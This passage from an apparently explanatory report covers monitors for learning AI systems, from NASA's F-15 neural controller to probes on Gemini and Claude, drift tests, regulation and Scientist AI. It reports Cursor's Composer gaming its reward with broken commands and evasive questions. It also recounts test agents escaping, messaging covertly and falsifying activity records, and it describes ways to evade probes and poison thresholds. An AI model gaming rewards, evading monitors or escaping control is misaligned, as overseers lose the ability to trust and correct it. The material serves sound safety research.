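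The four graphs had no large peaks before the failures, then rose sharply at frame 100. They returned almost to zero within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds, with the stuck stabilator, but took longer with the damaged aileron. Until the graphs fell, the network was still adapting and there was little reason to trust its output.

These functions measure how well the network represents the data it receives, not whether the data are correct. If a broken sensor sent a steady wrong reading, the network could learn it and the graphs would return to zero. The boundary around normal flight would still flag the data.

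The dissertation also describes a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network will need to become stable again. An operator could use this prediction as a deadline and have a monitor report when the network has not stabilized by then.

### Confidence in the network's output

The pilot depends on the network's current output, even before learning has settled. Liu's dissertation gives each output of the Dynamic Cell Structure network a validity index, calculated from statistics that the program collects during learning. In experiments with the flight control system, the index revealed poor fits where the data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

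The index suits a network that learns from a stored batch of data. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* recommends the Lyapunov functions when the controller adds one data point per cycle, because they respond to rapid changes in learning. It describes them as ineffective for learning in batches.

Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, express confidence as an error band around the output. Their tool treats the weights as uncertain. In the standard Bayesian calculation, D is the data so far, and the probability of an output u for the inputs b is

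p(u | b, D) = ∫ p(u | b, w) p(w | D) dw.

This averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving more influence to weights that fit the data well. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the band u ± 1.96σ should contain the true value 95% of the time.

For a network that computes a weighted sum, the contribution of uncertain weights is easy to work out. If the uncertainties are independent, then

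σ² = b₁²σ₁² + b₂²σ₂² + …

Suppose two weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and their inputs are 1 and 2. Then σ² is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, and the band extends 0.81 on either side of the output. Doubling both inputs would double the width of the band, so weights that are reliable in gentle flight can be unreliable in a violent manoeuvre.

Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations. In the first, with a healthy aircraft, the band widened a little after a pilot command and narrowed again as the network adapted. In the other two, a control surface stuck and the band became much wider. In one of these, the aircraft was close to losing stability, and the network's output had large waves and a wide band around it.

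Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later tested a confidence tool on the second design, in a simulator at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center. After a failure of the canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings, the tool's confidence band widened sharply. The pilot's next commands gave the network more to learn from, and the band narrowed. The band changed as expected, but there were too few runs to test whether it contains the true value 95% of the time.

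### The protections that flew

NASA's flight reports describe the aircraft's safety equipment in detail, and it includes none of these four monitors. Engineers instead limited what the network could do to the aircraft. They ran the network on a single separate processor, which was simpler than using several redundant ones but left no backup if that processor failed. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the greatest danger as a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

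The aircraft's four redundant flight computers ran the safety monitors and kept the conventional controller ready. One monitor compared the aircraft's state with fixed limits. For example, the network could operate only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between 0.55 and 0.95 times the speed of sound. If the aircraft left the permitted range, the computers switched the network off and returned control to the conventional controller. The Simplex architecture uses the same kind of fallback.

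A monitor that used fixed limits on the aircraft's motion reacted to hardovers too late or not at all. In a simulation by Larson and colleagues, it switched off the network when acceleration reached 6 g, or six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum still took the acceleration to about 10.5 g. The pilots had asked that no disengagement change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g. In another simulated hardover, the aircraft rolled without reaching the limit for sideways acceleration, so the monitor didn't intervene.

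The engineers added a floating limiter, which checks the network's commands before they reach the control surfaces. It surrounds the recent commands with a window. If c is the centre of the window, Δ the distance to each edge and u the network's command, the limiter passes on

min(max(u, c − Δ), c + Δ).

The centre follows the command at a limited speed. If the command stays at an edge, the limiter signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the network disengages. It also disengages if the command reaches fixed outer limits, however slowly.

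Suppose the window extends 50 units on either side of its centre, and the centre can move by 60 units per second. If the command jumps from 0 to 250, the limiter passes only 50 units at first. It is passing 56 units a tenth of a second later, when the timer for pitch runs out. If the command rises gradually to 250 over ten seconds, the limiter passes it unchanged because the window can keep up. The network must be able to build up a large command gradually to compensate for a tail surface that is permanently out of position.

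In simulation, the floating limiter reduced the peak after a hardover from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. Its window follows slow changes, so it has the same weakness as the box that widened every night in an earlier example, but the outer limits stop the window from following a command indefinitely.

The network's learning also had limits:

- Dead zones kept it from learning from small errors. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator without failures and set each dead zone 20% above the errors they observed.
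- Upper and lower limits on the weights restricted the size of the correction.
- Adjustable learning rates determined how quickly errors changed the weights.

The engineers also wanted to monitor the forces on the aircraft's structure with an onboard model. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. So people in the control room used the model instead, and the team flew only manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was at most 70% of what the structure was designed to withstand. The team later concluded that the model wasn't accurate enough to use on board anyway, because they had to keep adjusting its limits after flights.

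| Monitor or protection | What it checks or limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support Vector Data Description | Data entering the network | Simulator |
| Lyapunov functions | Whether learning settles | Simulator |
| Validity index | Reliability of each output | Simulator |
| Confidence tool | Uncertainty of each output | Simulator |
| Flight limits | The aircraft's state | Simulator and flight |
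| Floating limiter | The network's commands | Simulator and flight |
| Dead zones and weight limits | Learning | Simulator and flight |

### What happened in flight

In 2006, two pilots evaluated the network at 20,000 feet. They flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked one in a 3 g turn. They did this with the network off and on, first without failures and then with simulated ones. They rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings from 1 to 3 are satisfactory, and 7 or more means serious deficiencies.

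The F-15's canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the plane stable. In one failure, the flight computer multiplied this response by −0.5, so the canards moved the wrong way at half strength. The other failure froze the left stabilator in its position for steady flight ("trim") or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The table shows some of the ratings for precise tracking.

| Failure and task | Pilot | No failure | Network off | Network on |
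|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards, formation | A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Canards, formation | B | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator at trim, formation | A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stabilator at trim, formation | B | 2 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| Stabilator off by 2°, 3 g turn | B | 1 | 2.5 in pitch, 3 sideways | 6 in both |
| Stabilator off by 4°, 3 g turn | A | 2 | 4 | 5, or 3 after extra training manoeuvres |

The network helped with the canard failure in these tests, but its results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. It reduced some of the unwanted rolling and sideways motion, but it also made the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and make its movements larger.

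Pilots adapt too, which makes the ratings hard to interpret. With the network off and the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A rated precise tracking a 5 on one flight and a 3 on the next. Bosworth describes how pilots, to keep the damaged aircraft level, unconsciously moved the stick sideways whenever they pushed or pulled it. The network then had to learn from errors that already included the pilot's compensation.

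Stability measurements depend less on the pilots' opinions. For later flights with stronger canard failures, Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* calculates the phase margin, which is the extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. With a canard multiplier of −1.5, the margin was 17 degrees without learning and 46 degrees with it. At −0.5, it was about 47 degrees in both cases, so the network made little difference to the margin when the aircraft was already stable enough.

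But the weights did not always settle. After a standard series of manoeuvres at −1.5, the pilot repeated a test in which the stick moves back and forth at increasing speed. The weights kept changing, and one reached its lower limit of −0.5. These changes made the aircraft follow its reference model more closely but reduced its stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that further learning could eventually have made the control system interact with the aircraft's structural vibrations. The network learned only from tracking errors, and its learning rule did not measure the stability margin.

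Larson and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the second design's errors and weights stay within bounds. The flight result is compatible with the proof, because a weight can stay within bounds without converging. A monitor that tracked convergence could have flagged the continuing change. The floating limiter checks only for sudden or extreme commands, so it could not directly detect a shrinking margin.

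The limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements during normal flying. The few that occurred followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights show that the network could work within the limiter's restrictions, but the evidence that the limiter would stop a hardover comes from simulation.

### Why nobody had to interpret the network

Engineers could monitor this system without translating its internal state into concepts, because the network for pitch had only seven inputs and each weight had a known effect on the controls. For example, one weight strengthened the response to the current error, and another added a response to the angle of attack. The engineers had removed products of inputs to make each weight's effect easier to analyse. In flight, the weight on the current error changed consistently with the size of the canard failure, and the control room could follow the weights on a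 chart.

The network's goal was also explicit. The reference model specified the right response to each pilot command, and sensors measured the actual response within a fraction of a second, so both the network and its monitors received true values continuously. The dangers involved physical quantities, such as acceleration, rotation speed and structural load. The conventional controller provided a fallback.

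Even so, knowing what each weight did was not enough to predict how the network and the pilot would adapt to each other. Bomben and colleagues also had to tune the system extensively to make it work throughout its permitted range of flight. They admit that needing this much tuning contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

A language model lacks most of these advantages. It has millions or billions of weights, and engineers can't assign each one a physical effect. Its activations have thousands of dimensions, so 800 normal examples would cover ordinary requests far less completely than they cover seven flight measurements. As with Byrnes's Thought Assessors, no sensor supplies true values for honesty. A Lyapunov function could still track whether the model's training error was settling, but the error can also settle when the model has learned a harmful way to reduce it.

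Some narrower tasks come closer to the F-15's conditions. If a language model controls a machine, the machine's speed and position have physical limits that don't depend on what the model's activations mean. The operator can also restore an earlier version of the weights, much as the pilot could return to the conventional controller. But restoring the weights changes only what the model does next, so it can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

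## Deployed language models and the rules for products that learn

Companies that sell access to large language models already run probes on them. The weights don't change between releases, so probing these models is easier than probing a network that is still training.

### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the findings informed the probes Google now runs in its public Gemini products. Having a comparably capable language model read every request could double the cost of answering it. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as that second model because it reuses activations that the first model computes anyway.

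The probe reads the activations at one middle layer for every token of the user's prompt, but not for the answer. A prompt can be a million tokens long, with a short harmful request hidden among collections of harmless code. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If ten tokens in a prompt of 100,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999, which looks harmless. In the tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

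Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging all the scores can cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that takes a weighted average of every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. They compared it with the simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text.

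| Test prompts | Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
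| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known tricks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These rates come from test collections and could differ on Gemini's live traffic. When choosing the threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. Even so, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary short prompts.

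The probe can classify the prompts it scores clearly low or clearly high and leave the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods don't do much against attackers who keep adapting to the monitor.

Their main text gives no procedure for rebuilding the probe when Google replaces the model, but it indicates how much work that would take. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate data. An automatic search also tried about 2,500 designs. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts alone. A new model would need its own fitted probe but could probably reuse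 the design.

Shire and Kim cite the Gemini probes as an example of commercial use, but they say that replacing a model while keeping the same probe is an assumption of their own study. They measured a rise in false alarms from 1% to 15%, which shows what could happen in that case but isn't evidence that any company works this way.

### Probes on Claude

Anthropic's probe also follows the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

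final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh the probe. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system judges requests without affecting users. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the whole system flagged about 500. Nobody reports how many of those were harmful, but even if none were, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries and puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

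Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes against cyber misuse as well.

The team had first tried its probe on Claude Sonnet 4, so the approach has already moved to a newer model at least once. The main text doesn't describe how much work this took or how well the old probe would have done on the new model.

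A company that resets the threshold for each release also has to protect the harmless prompts it uses to set it. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target of flagging 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of the stored prompts with harmful ones that score very high, the threshold rises to their level. In Shire and Kim's simulation of this attack, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

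### Models retrained within hours

Cursor can update its Composer model every five hours, and it has updated its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, even faster. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next learning step took 1.5 to 2 hours (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Tab learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

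0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best when it makes only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Before each release of Composer, Cursor tests the updated model for significant losses in performance, using its own CursorBench among other tests. Jackson and colleagues mention no check that reads activations. When they compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor has since moved to Composer 2.5, which is built on the open model Kimi K2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

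Composer still learned ways to cheat its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, such as by sending a broken command. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of solving a task. An honest attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken command scores nothing. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor stopped this by counting broken commands as failures.

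Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. A simple count of edits was enough to detect the new habit, but only because the habit changed a quantity Cursor already measured.

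The published error rates for Gemini and Claude come from probes on models with fixed weights, whereas Cursor's reports describe checks on the behaviour of a model that changes quickly. These sources are good evidence of what companies do now, but they can't show how well a probe would work on a commercial model that changes every few hours, or on future models that learn from every conversation.

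### Measuring drift from behaviour

A customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't read its activations, and the provider may update the model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore built a test that needs only the model's answers. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The test works as follows:

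1. Write 30 questions about one disposition, for example whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and phrase each in six ways.
2. Put all 180 versions to the old and the new model, twice each. A separate language model classifies every answer as aligned or not.
3. Compare the two rounds from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any difference is noise.
4. Compare the old and new models question by question, and calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time.

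The last figure equals 2.8 standard errors. The six phrasings of a question tend to get similar answers, so only the 30 questions count as independent. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test that can detect a change of 8 percentage points with 30 questions needs 120 questions to detect a change of 4 points.

Such a calculation is necessary because the rates that researchers report are often tiny. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

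Kaplan tried the test on two open models. On questions about self-interest, the smallest drift it could detect was about 3 points for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights that reasoned in writing before answering. The limit was 6.5 to 8 points with this reasoning switched off, and 8 to 11 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Most of the noise came from the models' own random variation. The classifier's consistent errors largely cancel out because they affect the model both before and after an update, unless the update changes something the classifier can't recognise.

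Kaplan produced drift of a known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows how much the Qwen model's rate of aligned answers about self-interest changed relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far its activations moved along a direction for power-seeking, as a fraction of the shift caused by training only on harmful answers.

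| Harmful share of training | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At 75%, the model passed the test with reasoning but clearly failed it without, although the weights were the same. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing a model with and without it.

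The change was visible in the activations even when it did not appear in the answers, but the activations also shifted after harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking measurement about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers about self-interest less aligned. An alarm based on this measurement would need to compare an update with a harmless one of similar size.

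Kaplan didn't test closed models or updates by their providers, where the conditions are harder. Results for the same unmodified Qwen model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and a customer can't choose the server. Small updates are also hard to detect individually. If each update lowered the rate of aligned answers by 0.5 points, a test that compares each version with the original and can reliably detect only drops of at least 3.2 points wouldn't reliably detect the decline until the seventh update, or after 35 hours at Cursor's pace.

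A model might also recognise the test and behave differently during it. Two language models rated how much the questions looked like a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like a test, but the experiment didn't include a model that hides its drift on purpose.

### Approval for products that keep changing

In medicine and aviation, a regulator approves a product before people can use it, so it must also decide when an updated version counts as a new product. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, first issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how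 the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on new scans every three months if each version detects at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test. Retraining it to find tumours would change its purpose and require a new application. A fixed minimum prevents many small losses from adding up unnoticed, but the test must also be large enough. If the test has 200 scans that show bleeding, a version with a true detection rate of 93% would pass about one time in six.

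The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Providers of many of these systems carry out the assessment themselves. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider therefore has to predict what learning may change, which is easier for a program with one narrow task than for a general language model.

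Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. For example, a hiring program that learns from the careers of the people it selected gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so it may keep repeating an early mistake. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems apply only several years later. Neither the Act nor the FDA's guidance requires a monitor that reads activations.

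Aviation rules are stricter. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. An aircraft manufacturer could retrain a network on the ground with data from earlier flights and seek approval for the new version, but the guidance includes no way to approve a network that changes its weights in flight. NASA was able to fly such a network on its F-15 because the plane was a research aircraft and the network had limited authority.

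## Whether a capable monitor has to be an agent

In the monitors now in commercial use, a probe scores the activations and a language model reads and scores the doubtful cases, but neither plans an investigation. A network that keeps learning may find harmful methods that nobody has labelled, and detecting those could take more than scoring. Whether the monitor would then have to be an agent depends on which abilities the detection requires.

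### Knowledge, search and goals

Take the programming agent from an earlier example, which learns to free up space by changing the settings of a backup tool that later deletes the files. A monitor that catches this might need three different things:

- Knowledge of the domain connects the changed setting with the lost files.
- Search means gathering evidence over many steps, with each step chosen in the light of the last. The monitor might read the tool's manual, run the tool on test files and then look for similar changes elsewhere.
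- Goals of its own are preferences about the world that outlast the task, such as a preference for staying in operation.

A system can have one of these without the others.

| System | Domain knowledge | Search over many steps | Goals beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield for a water tank | Flow limits supplied by its builders | None in operation | None |
| Weather model | Detailed | None | None |
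| Probe on a large model | Borrowed from the model's activations | None | None |
| Auditing agent | Its own, plus what its tools find | Yes | None intended |

An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another network. It is an agent in the ordinary sense because it chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal, but that goal can be limited to the investigation.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues similarly divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They argue that people can lose control only of a system that has all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

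### The case that capability brings agency

Interpreting something new is open-ended, and a monitor that chooses each test based on earlier results can need far fewer tests than one with a fixed list. If a six-digit lock clicks whenever the next digit is right, someone who listens for the clicks needs at most 60 tries, ten for each digit. Someone who has to write down every combination in advance may need a million. Search only helps, though, if the monitor can detect partial success. Many hidden faults give no such signal, and the adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report secret codes failed every time.

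A recent incident shows how scattered the evidence can be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared package service as early as May. OpenAI noticed some unauthorised communication but didn't recognise the wider risk until its security monitoring set off a broader investigation on July 19. By then, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had also found ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. A program that checks one message at a time could easily have passed most of these messages, and no single log could be trusted, so a person or a program had to combine evidence from many sources.

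A mathematical result seems to support the same conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at many long tasks must contain a model of its environment. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

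The proof recovers this estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot works with a valve that sticks on 30% of attempts. An observer offers it a pair of goals for its next ten attempts. If the robot first presses a green button, it succeeds when the valve sticks at most k times, and if it first presses a red button, it succeeds when the valve sticks more than k times. The chance of at most two sticks is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a competent robot presses red for k = 2 and green for k = 3. From this change in the robot's choice, the observer can infer that the valve sticks about three times in ten, without reading the robot's weights.

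Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it reaches every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If P is the true probability, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the valve, with δ at 10%, the bound is about 10 percentage points for n = 51 and 3 points for n = 501, so longer tasks require a more accurate model. The bound is weak for rare events, and many of the dangers a monitor has to foresee are rare. For an event with a probability of 1% and n = 51, the estimate could lie anywhere between 0 and 3%, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

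Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment if its failure rate is below one half, although the estimate becomes less precise. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

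### What the theorem implies for a monitor

The theorem shows that an agent that succeeds at long tasks has a world model. It doesn't show that anything with a world model is an agent. A weather model, for example, predicts storms but has no goals. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, which they describe as essentially world models, as an alternative to agents. They also stress that they prove only that the world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

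A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Nobody can work out anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. A monitor that only judges the present input has no long tasks, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem could apply to an auditing agent, with the network under investigation as its environment. An auditor that succeeded at a wide range of long investigations would have to contain a fairly accurate model of how that network responds, but having such a model wouldn't by itself make a monitor able to search. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, which is true of a saved copy of the network's weights but not of a network that keeps learning.

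If the monitored network is a general agent, it must contain information about what its actions lead to, and more of it as it becomes more capable. A monitor could use that information instead of learning its own, which may be the most useful consequence for people who build monitors. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's world model for safety checks. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so a weight update doesn't invalidate it the way it can invalidate a probe. But the method is hard to apply to large environments. Their test environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and nobody can list the states of the world in which a language model operates.

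### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposal, called Scientist AI, is to give the monitor as much knowledge as possible and no goals. Its central component is a Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause particular harms. In Lu and Bengio's example, the Predictor would estimate how likely a software patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and a separate rule would decide whether to install it.

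*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the rule that compares the odds of harm with and without the action. If the action would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of 5.2, whose natural logarithm is 1.65. The system withholds the action if this logarithm exceeds a fixed threshold α, and can then switch to a safe fallback.

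Keeping the rule outside the network matters because it keeps the operator's preferences out of the Predictor. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a classifier trained simply to fit its observations has no preferences, but one that artificially counts one class twice as heavily does. An operator who fears missed attacks more than false alarms can lower the threshold and leave the Predictor's probabilities unchanged, which records that preference in a line of code anyone can inspect.

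Two conditions on the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor's weights. The first is that the Predictor learns from data that record who said what, rather than learning to continue human text, which might teach it human drives. If a company claims that its product is safe, the data record that the company made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

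The other condition is that training must never reward a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Even choosing the version that led to the fewest complaints would violate this condition. The consequences of an answer may enter the data for a later training run, but only as observations for the Predictor to explain.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because causing a serious, complicated harm would take many underestimates of risk that fit together. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks among those with the same training error, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

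The inequality is easy to accept, but what it implies depends on the values of R and C, which nobody has measured for a real network. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. They concede that R could be much larger if the dangerous errors barely affect the training error. To test C, they propose checking whether any information available to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous.

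### Objections to the predictor

A useful system may have to run experiments, look things up and adapt, but the whole system can do this without the Predictor doing so. Ordinary, inspectable code outside the network sends the search requests and passes the results to the Predictor as further evidence. If a trained component chooses the searches, it should be judged by how much it improves the predictions, not by its effects on the world. Search is still necessary in this design, but it happens outside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of the surrounding code to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover the part of the system that acts.

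Turning the Predictor into an agent may take very little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could do it by repeatedly asking the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carrying out the answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a related worry that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an agent to do it. Bengio's answer to both is to have the Predictor check each question and answer for harm, but this works only to the extent that the Predictor recognises the danger.

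In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that the differences between Scientist AI and networks trained by reward no longer hold at a high level of capability. The reply made a weaker claim than the paper, that a training signal is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes and the longer its time horizon. This claim about degrees of risk seems easier to defend. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he could have communicated his emphasis on non-agentic predictors better, and agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people have appreciated.

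ARC's problem of the reporter that simulates a person also arises here. The Predictor has to output the considerations it relies on in words, and training penalises inconsistent statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs it can't express in words could remain hidden. They also exclude mistakes due to too little data, deliberate misuse and inputs designed to mislead the Predictor.

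This design has not been built yet, and the step that turns raw text into records of who said what exists only as a list of requirements. As a short-term measure, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning an existing language model into a guardrail. This would give weaker assurances because the starting model has already learned from human text and rewards.

The paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but the Predictor learns only in separate training runs on fixed data. A network that learns every few hours could therefore become more capable than the Predictor between runs. The Predictor can be given new documents as context before its next run, which helps if the network's advantage comes from facts that someone has written down, but helps less if it comes from a new skill.

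### Borrowing the watched network's knowledge

Some tests suggest that a monitor can work with far less capability. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used artificial examples to train probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes still worked on varied real-world data. They did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, whether prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used about a millionth of the computation.

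The probe can do this because the watched network has already interpreted the text. Recognizing that a question about medication comes from someone in danger takes knowledge of medicine and of people. The network needs that knowledge to answer well, so the probe only has to find where the result appears in the activations, whereas a separate language model has to acquire the same knowledge itself. If the network improves, the knowledge available to the probe improves too.

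A small monitor can therefore keep up with a capable learner's knowledge, as long as the learner represents the relevant distinction and someone maintains the probe. Updates sometimes damaged even Duan's probes for high-stakes situations. A maintained probe still detects only the distinction its labels define.

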